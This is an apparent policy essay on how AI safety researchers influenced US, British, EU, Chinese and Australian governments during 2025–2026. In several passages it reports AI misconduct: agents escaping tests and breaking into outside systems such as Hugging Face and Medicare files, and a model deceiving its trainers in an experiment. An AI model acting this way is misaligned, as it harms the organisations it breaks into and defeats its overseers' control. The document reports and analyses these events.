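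Researchers supplied much of what SB 53 contains, and company opposition probably helped decide what it left out. Governor Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stronger bill. The two decisions are hard to compare because Trump had revoked Biden's AI executive order in the meantime, and California could no longer expect the federal government to collect safety reports. Still, Newsom's signature shows that he did not oppose all regulation of frontier AI.

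In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to IAPP, they require the state to designate independent organisations that will assess frontier models, and to keep a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires a kill switch. He signed them in the same week that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic alarmed Congress, but the state legislature had already passed both. OpenAI announced its support for the auditor law at about the time Newsom announced his signature, too late to have influenced many votes.

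### One institute, three names

The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, a complaint similar to Cruz's about Biden's order. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale. The second name change probably followed from Trump's September order that officials call AI "super intelligence".

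Neither change seems to have followed an incident or a researcher's advice. The institute's work continued after the first change, since companies kept voluntarily giving it their newest models. By May 2026 intelligence agencies were competing with Commerce to test models, which suggests that officials had come to value the tests more even after dropping the word "safety". WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask whether changes in leadership and staffing have weakened the institute.

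### The fight over preemption

Companies have pressed for one national rule to replace the different rules in each state. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July, after Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise she had negotiated with Senator Ted Cruz. She was worried mainly about children online and about musicians whose voices AI could copy. Many governors and state attorneys general, including Republicans, also objected. The ban might have blocked SB 53, California's AI safety law, so that law exists partly because of people who opposed the ban for other reasons.

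Trump then tried to achieve the same end without Congress by issuing an order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The following spring, the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override much of the states' AI legislation. The task force remains in place whoever controls Congress, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026).

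By mid-2026 lawmakers were considering preemption of state AI laws in exchange for federal safety rules. The FRONTIER Act proposes this trade, and Senate negotiators considered a narrower one. Since the November election, Democrats have mostly described federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says preemption by Congress is far less likely. AP reported in December that lawmakers still had not agreed on preemption.

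### Elmore's three conditions

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could prompt governments to act. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, had often heard colleagues say that they could only hope for one. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, argued that an event changes people's minds only under three conditions:

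1. It gives people evidence that they already know would mean AI is dangerous and needs urgent action.
2. They can recognise this quickly.
3. They can tell what to do next.

Elmore imagined an AI that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients. In her scenario, one hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have made up their minds or lost interest. Elmore concluded that campaigners have to explain the danger before an incident, the same work they would do if no incident were coming.

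She gave two examples of wasted warnings. Researchers had long said that a model deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop, but when an Anthropic experiment found something like it, they argued about whether it counted. They also argued about whether chatbots had really passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Her example of a successful warning was her own reaction to ChatGPT, which led her to leave her job and start campaigning. Her reaction shows how her conditions might work for one unusually well-prepared person, but it is little evidence of how legislators would respond.

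A commenter under her post quoted a sharper objection by the writer Gwern, who called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so anyone who wants to carry on can treat the near miss as proof of safety. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* similarly observes that people dismissed earlier escape attempts by AI because the attempts were rare and happened in contrived tests. Another commenter, Stefan Torges, was more hopeful. He cited political science research on shocks that briefly make new policy possible, though he agreed that using such an opportunity takes a lot of preparation.

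Three events in 2026 can serve as a rough test. The ratings below are judgements based on how politicians responded.

| Event | Did officials already know what it would mean? | Could they recognise it quickly? | Was the next step clear? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring | Yes for cyberattacks, much less for loss of control | Yes, because Anthropic itself limited the release | Yes: test such models before release |
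| Breach of Hugging Face, July | Only those who had followed the debate on loss of control | Fairly quickly, once OpenAI identified its own agents | Partly: shutdown powers and incident reports |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September | It revealed what staff believed and offered no new test result | Yes, he said it in plain words | No, and politicians proposed many different things |

### Mythos and the postponed order

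Mythos's hacking ability posed a kind of danger that officials already understood. They spent weeks drafting an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give the government new models up to 90 days before release. Trump postponed the order on 21 May, while executives were travelling to Washington for the signing (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

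David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, had reportedly indicated that week that he would not oppose the order. He then phoned Trump to object, as did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks feared that voluntary testing would become a licence in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. Trump told reporters he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most capable models of this kind, had both supported the order, but Trump sided with Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg, who had called him last.

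Trump gave China as his reason, but Sacks held the same view about China, and Musk and Zuckerberg had their own models to sell. Nobody outside the White House can tell whether fear of China changed Trump's mind or gave him a respectable reason to do what his allies wanted. More than 60 of his own supporters, including Steve Bannon, had also pressed him that week, signing a letter that asked him to test and approve powerful models.

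Twelve days after the postponement, Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme. Mythos led an administration that disliked regulation to take up government testing, but not to make it compulsory. The administration also responded more to publicity than to risk. According to Kahn, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies but did not examine the expansion of access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same way, although GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests.

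### Hugging Face, Coxon and the Senate bill

The Hugging Face breach was harder to dismiss as just a laboratory finding, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company during a test. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But the Stop Rogue AI Act, whose sponsors cited the breach, did not come until 9 September. Senator Josh Hawley announced his subcommittee's investigation of OpenAI that same week.

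Congress reacted to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic in protest. He said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

Politicians responded with very different ideas. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* lists a special session of Congress, a new regulator like those for nuclear power and aircraft, kill switches and urgent talks with China. One policy adviser said it was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". That must be an exaggeration, since senators had questioned researchers at the 2023 forums and employees had already given warnings, but it may describe how the week felt to members who had never taken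 an interest.

Coxon's resignation drew a broader response than the breach, although it offered no new evidence about what AI can do. This does not fit Elmore's first condition well. One explanation is that politicians find it easier to judge a person who gives up a job than a technical report about agents. Another, which Elmore would probably give, is that Mythos and Hugging Face had prepared them. The resignation also coincided with OpenAI's campaign for mandatory national rules. These effects are hard to separate because all of this happened within a few months, and Congress had already heard about Hugging Face when it heard about Coxon.

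Coxon's resignation may have hurried senators working on a bipartisan safety bill by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, but it can't have caused the bill, because they were already discussing it. Sources close to the Senate talks told Semafor that the resignation had largely motivated the bill, as IAPP reports. But Thune, the Republican leader, had told Reuters in July that the bill would address "catastrophic risks", according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

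A bipartisan AI safety bill was gaining momentum on 10 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported disputes over how far the bill should go. The negotiators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. They were also considering giving the courts a role in blocking unsafe models, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026).

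On 16 September Senator John Kennedy said an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). He planned to ask the Senate to pass a much narrower bill by unanimous consent, which would require a kill switch controlled by companies. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

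The approaching election partly explains the failure. The House had only one more week in session before its break, and senators had not settled what they wanted the law to do. Elmore's third condition was missing in practice, because Congress had many possible next steps but no finished text with enough votes to pass.

### The companies' appeal and Trump's answer

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk agreed. Two days later Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush a law. The executives' appeal came so close in time to Coxon's resignation, Geoffrey Hinton's briefing of Congress and the open letter "Pacing the Frontier"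 that nobody can measure the effect of any one of them.

This episode weakens the common claim that the United States lacks AI rules because AI companies block them. Several of the largest companies were now asking to slow down, and the president still refused. However, it is easier for an executive to agree that AI should develop more slowly than to support a particular bill, and other technology companies had not changed their position.

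Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed a White House accord under which internal and external auditors would assess the safety of their systems. Trump called it "morally binding". The idea of outside auditors came from bills then before Congress, but the accord left out the bills' penalties. The accord cannot have ended the Senate talks by itself, because they had stalled before the signing, although some senators may have known it was coming.

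Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Jay Clayton leads. It has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times, its reported charter covers standards for advanced models, cybersecurity and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Vice President JD Vance is a member, and Sacks is an outside participant. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He did not name safety researchers separately, but they could take part through a public interest group or a company.

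The task force may still recommend a binding rule on incident reports. Clayton told a television interviewer that developers are responsible if their products hack websites (MeriTalk, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objected that the task force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Biden's reporting rule disappeared because it lacked one too.

### The November election

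Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and won in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December Democrats held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44.

The election result is weak evidence that voters want limits on frontier AI. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but the question combined the two. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. He also reports that Leading the Future, the industry-funded political network, lost the only competitive race it entered, while groups that favour safety rules did well. He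 expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less, though one lost race is weak support for that prediction.

The new majorities can hold hearings and compel executives to testify. Passing a law is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which would take every Democrat and four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone votes and no Democrat defects.

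Democrats don't all want the same law. Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has named the effect of data centres on electricity bills as a priority. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not accepted the changes, and she may go ahead without him. Doing so could please Democrats who want to protect California's laws but lose her Republican votes she will need.

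Forecasts of what Congress will pass vary widely. Hashim expects a law stronger than the original FRONTIER Act within months, and thinks Trump might sign it because he hates losing and will blame his advisers for misleading him. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the bills are unlikely to become law while Trump remains president. It also quotes Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, who thinks a law is much more likely than people expect, either after a crisis or as part of a bill that Congress must pass every year. Opponents of strict rules see Trump's veto as an advantage. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the veto gives Congress a reason to write light rules that Trump would accept.

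Hashim's prediction about Trump seems too confident for an article written the morning after the election. On 6 November Trump said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. Attaching a narrow measure, such as incident reporting, to an annual bill looks more plausible, because Trump's own task force is already considering such a measure and he would have to veto the whole bill to block it.

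### What officials already had to hand

Researchers' influence is easier to see in what proposals say than in the decision to make them. In 2026, politicians took up several ideas that had existed for years.

| Idea | Earlier version | Use in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability to shut a model down | SB 1047, in 2024 | The AI Kill Switch Act and Kennedy's narrower bill |
| Licensed outside assessors | A 2019 proposal by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield | SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act |
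| Government tests before release | The AI Safety Institute's voluntary agreements with companies, from 2024 | Trump's June order and the Senate negotiators' plan for government auditors |
| Incident reports | SB 53, in 2025 | House Democrats' request that five companies report incidents within 48 hours |

The kill switch has the clearest history. Representative Ro Khanna was among the eight Californians who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, but in September 2026 he publicly backed kill switches, a device from that bill. He may always have preferred a federal law to a state one. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill within two weeks of the Hugging Face breach, which is easier to do when a bill's main provision has already been debated in public.

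Similar ideas can also have a common source outside AI. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared testing AI to approving drugs, Khanna mentioned nuclear power and aviation, and Clayton has cited the way financial regulators manage risk. An official who has never met a safety researcher could get the idea of audits and incident reports from any of these fields. "Recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build its successors, is harder to trace to another field. Trahan's revised bill would require developers to disclose and audit it, and MIRI's researchers were writing about it long before most members of Congress had heard of it. But the idea may have reached Trahan through companies, since in September OpenAI cited worry about it as a reason for national rules.

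Some House members are now preparing for the next incident. In November, members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran co-chairs and more than two dozen have joined. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to ask its contacts in industry, government and intelligence what caused it and then advise Congress on a response. Researchers who want the next warning to lead to more than a week of proposals could give the caucus, in advance, an agreed way to classify incidents and a short bill for each class.

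## How Britain, the EU, China and others compare

Britain hired safety researchers, the European Union asked them to help write its rules, and China's leaders hear about AI safety mostly from a few senior scientists at home. Britain gained a lot of expertise but little legal power. The EU has much more, but by early December 2026 it had not penalized any frontier developer.

### Britain's institute

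In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce to help the country build and adopt advanced AI. Two months later it appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just written an article warning of a race to "God-like AI". Hogarth recruited researchers from universities and companies and made testing models for dangers the taskforce's main work. This should encourage people who worry that engaging governments will backfire, because money meant partly for national competitiveness ended up paying for safety research. But Britain could not have won a race against American companies, so it had less to give up by focusing on safety than Washington would.

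In November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of catastrophic harm and of AI that does not follow human intentions. Several developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and other countries soon announced their own institutes.

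By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Its technical leaders included people who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every model it had tested. It also reported progress. One kind of attack took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Without its own testers, the government would have had to rely on the companies' claims about both points.

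The institute depends on the companies' cooperation because it cannot demand a model, delay a release or make a developer fix a flaw. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful developers. Kraus (2025) reports in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the new government kept putting off legislation while it published a plan to expand the use of AI. In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute, which then said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain still had no frontier AI law when its government refused to back the superintelligence ban in autumn 2026.

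Whittlestone gives a good reason why the institute has lasted. Even a government that cares more about growth or defence than about safety can use people who know what new models can do. But the institute may also make a law seem less urgent, because ministers can point to it when critics ask what they are doing. A government that relies on companies to give it access voluntarily also has a reason not to antagonise them. Nobody can say whether Britain would have legislated without the institute, but five years of lobbying for a testing body could leave a country with excellent tests and no way to act on the results.

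### Writing the EU's code of practice

The EU AI Act contains little detail on how developers should assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable models. The Commission therefore appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part from September 2024. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award and warns about loss of control, chaired the group on reducing technical risks. Two of the vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, had helped build the British institute.

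The final code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four risks from their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Including loss of control was an unusual success for safety researchers, since governments often address weapons and cyberattacks but leave it out. Signatories must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept and, with some exceptions, let outside evaluators test these models.

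Companies influenced the code too. The Commission held separate workshops for them, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that they had better access to the drafters than civil society did. Between drafts, large-scale discrimination moved from the risks every signatory must assess to a list of risks to consider, and the exceptions to outside testing grew. Industry had asked for a shorter and more flexible code, but the drafters may have made some of these changes to concentrate on the gravest dangers. Meta refused to sign even the final version, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, though both must still obey the Act.

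The code might never have existed if France had got its way. Kraus writes that France first proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy about 18 months later in arguing for self-regulation. In between, the French company Mistral raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the Act could kill the company. France changed its position before Trump returned to office, so American pressure cannot explain the change. Governments can evidently become less keen on regulation once they have a domestic developer to protect.

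### The Commission's first four months

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models, its AI Office sent developers a first set of questions, with extra ones for the makers of the most capable models. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its tests. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

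OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had meanwhile broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the Commission asked both companies about this in October. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the Commission followed up on 6 November with more specific questions about how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture.

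Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Anthropic, for example, found its three break-ins only after reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A duty to report incidents is of limited use if companies have not noticed them, so regulators may also need to require companies to search their records.

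It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so specialists think it does not apply, Hardwareluxx reports. But a Commission official said the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest the escapes could instead be treated as evidence that the companies assessed their risks badly. If the specialists are right, the EU's strong powers may begin only after the stage at which some researchers expect the worst accidents.

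On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, it had only asked for information and was studying the replies. Formal proceedings could lead to fines and to a quarrel with Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

Safety researchers now have official positions in this system. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chairs the scientific panel that can warn the Commission about a model. Its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led the think tank The Future Society. In November The Future Society, CeSIA and the Swiss group Pour Demain published an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the rules fully, including by removing models from the market if necessary. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI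 Act Newsletter #115* that the letter also asked for staff and tools to check companies' claims about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. That request may matter more than the call for fines, because the Commission can hardly penalise a misleading test result if nobody there can repeat the test.

### Who advises China's leaders

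Chinese scientists have some access to their leaders, but outsiders can seldom see what they say or whether it has any effect. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chairs an official expert committee on AI governance. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner also at Tsinghua, has publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Since 2023, he and other Chinese scientists have met Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and others at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval.

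These meetings resemble the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War and share one of their problems. Scientists who speak freely abroad may have little influence at home, and those with influence may have to follow the official position.

Official Chinese texts mention both danger and competition. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China needed systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies, and he also called for self-reliance in chips and software. A safety framework that a Chinese standards committee revised in September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks, but the framework is voluntary. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a phrase that an English reader takes to mean preventing an AI takeover may be about hackers or forbidden political content.

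The Chinese government, unlike the American government, has the power to make companies pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public. So far the tests have mostly concerned content, but if officials became worried about loss of control, they could add other tests without creating a new approval system.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their statements side by side, and they are nearly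 identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence".

The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power station. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. But the announcement did not define an incident or name the officials who would answer a call. Safety researchers could help define an incident and identify evidence that one government could use to show the other that a model had acted without orders.

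Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. None of the written statements from the talks include this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

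The US and China had scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report that is apparently the only public source for the date. Bessent had said he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. There seems to be no public report that the meeting took place, though officials may have met without announcing it.

### Concern or diplomacy

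People who think Beijing's concern is genuine can point to the Politburo session and the safety framework, since Chinese leaders gain little abroad by instructing their own officials. China also signed the Bletchley declaration two years before Trump took an interest in the subject. An American official who says China will never accept limits has to explain why its leaders keep raising the danger.

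The opposing view is that talking about safety requires almost nothing of China and helps it seek better treatment on trade and chips. The trade officials Bessent and He Lifeng led the September dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, and China's ministries objected. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. That aim is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep people in charge.

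Both readings could be right, and the American statements are open to the same doubt. Bessent said that the military understanding would not affect competition, and VOA quotes Trump rejecting "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to talk, but he considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about Trump, news that China was catching up could end the talks when they were most needed.

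Actions that require some sacrifice would be better evidence than speeches. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking. Chinese companies would lose some customers under such controls, but the controls would also keep valuable tools away from rivals. A much clearer sign would be a Chinese regulator holding back a leading domestic model because it had resisted human control in a test. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the US and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which could be a step toward this.

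### Summits and the United Nations

The summits that began at Bletchley soon lost their focus on safety. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, France announced huge investments, Vice President Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Kraus points out that the G7's statement on AI that June did not contain the word "safety". He attributes the change partly to Trump and partly to lobbying, competition with China and AI's commercial success.

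One surviving product of the Bletchley summit is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned there. Bengio led about 100 experts in summarising the evidence on AI's risks. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report deliberately recommends no policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree with each other to support it. An official in a country with no AI institute can use it to check a company's claims, but nobody has to act on its findings.

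The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI as well as its Global Dialogue, and its Security Council held a briefing on the subject in September 2026. The Council can in principle bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so any limit it set on frontier AI would need their agreement.

### Australia and the other middle powers

In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Australia opened an inquiry after one of the agents reached non-public files from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The country had announced an AI safety institute in late 2025 but had no law aimed at frontier models. Australian officials can investigate harm within their borders and tell other governments what they learn, but they need the company's help to inspect a training run in California.

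This is the main argument against spending much effort on "middle powers", countries with some international influence but no leading AI developer. A researcher who persuades every Australian minister may not change any decision at OpenAI. The United States can also punish countries that try to regulate its companies. According to Kraus, Trump issued an order in February 2025 that set out plans for tariffs and other measures against foreign rules that discriminate against American technology firms. In November 2026 he announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres outside the United States. If he carries this out, other countries will have fewer chips within their borders to inspect.

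The case for engaging middle powers starts with access. ControlAI reached many British and Canadian legislators with only a few staff, which would be much harder in Washington. These governments also have little prospect of building AGI first, so alarming them is less likely to start a race. Some control things that frontier developers need, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Middle powers can also draft an agreement before the great powers want one. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the November open letter asked the EU to support. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them.

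According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the EU has renewed its push for a global AI agreement since the American midterms because it believes a weakened Trump will find it harder to resist. That seems optimistic while he can still veto laws and threaten tariffs. Work on middle powers looks most useful when it gives a country something others can adopt, such as a definition of an incident or a shared test. A declaration from the parliament of a country with no frontier developer is much less useful unless it influences Washington or Beijing.

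### Expertise, law and leverage

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the powers and events described above.

| State | How researchers got in | Expertise in government | Legal power over frontier models | Leverage over American developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Jobs at the institute | Strong | Very little | Mostly goodwill, though Google DeepMind is based in London |
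| EU | Drafting the code; seats on the scientific panel | Growing | Strong once a model is on sale, disputed before that | Access to a large market |
| China | Senior scientists and standards committees | Strong in universities and state laboratories, hard to judge in ministries | Strong over services at home | Very little directly; more through talks with Washington |
| Australia | Advice and a new institute | Small | General laws only | Very little |

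Britain's experience shows that hiring experts does not guarantee a law, but not that hiring them was a mistake, because the EU later drew on people who had learned the work in Britain. In the EU, researchers wrote loss of control into rules that developers accepted, though the Commission has not yet had to defend those rules in court or recall a popular product. Chinese officials have expressed both concern about AI's risks and a determination to compete in the same speech.

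Four cases cannot separate the effects of expertise, law and market size, especially since the cases influenced one another. Bengio worked on both the EU code and the international report, several governments copied Britain's institute, and all of them reacted to the same American companies and president. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether persuading Washington would backfire, because Britain and Australia, unlike the United States, could not have launched a serious race to superintelligence even if they had wanted to.
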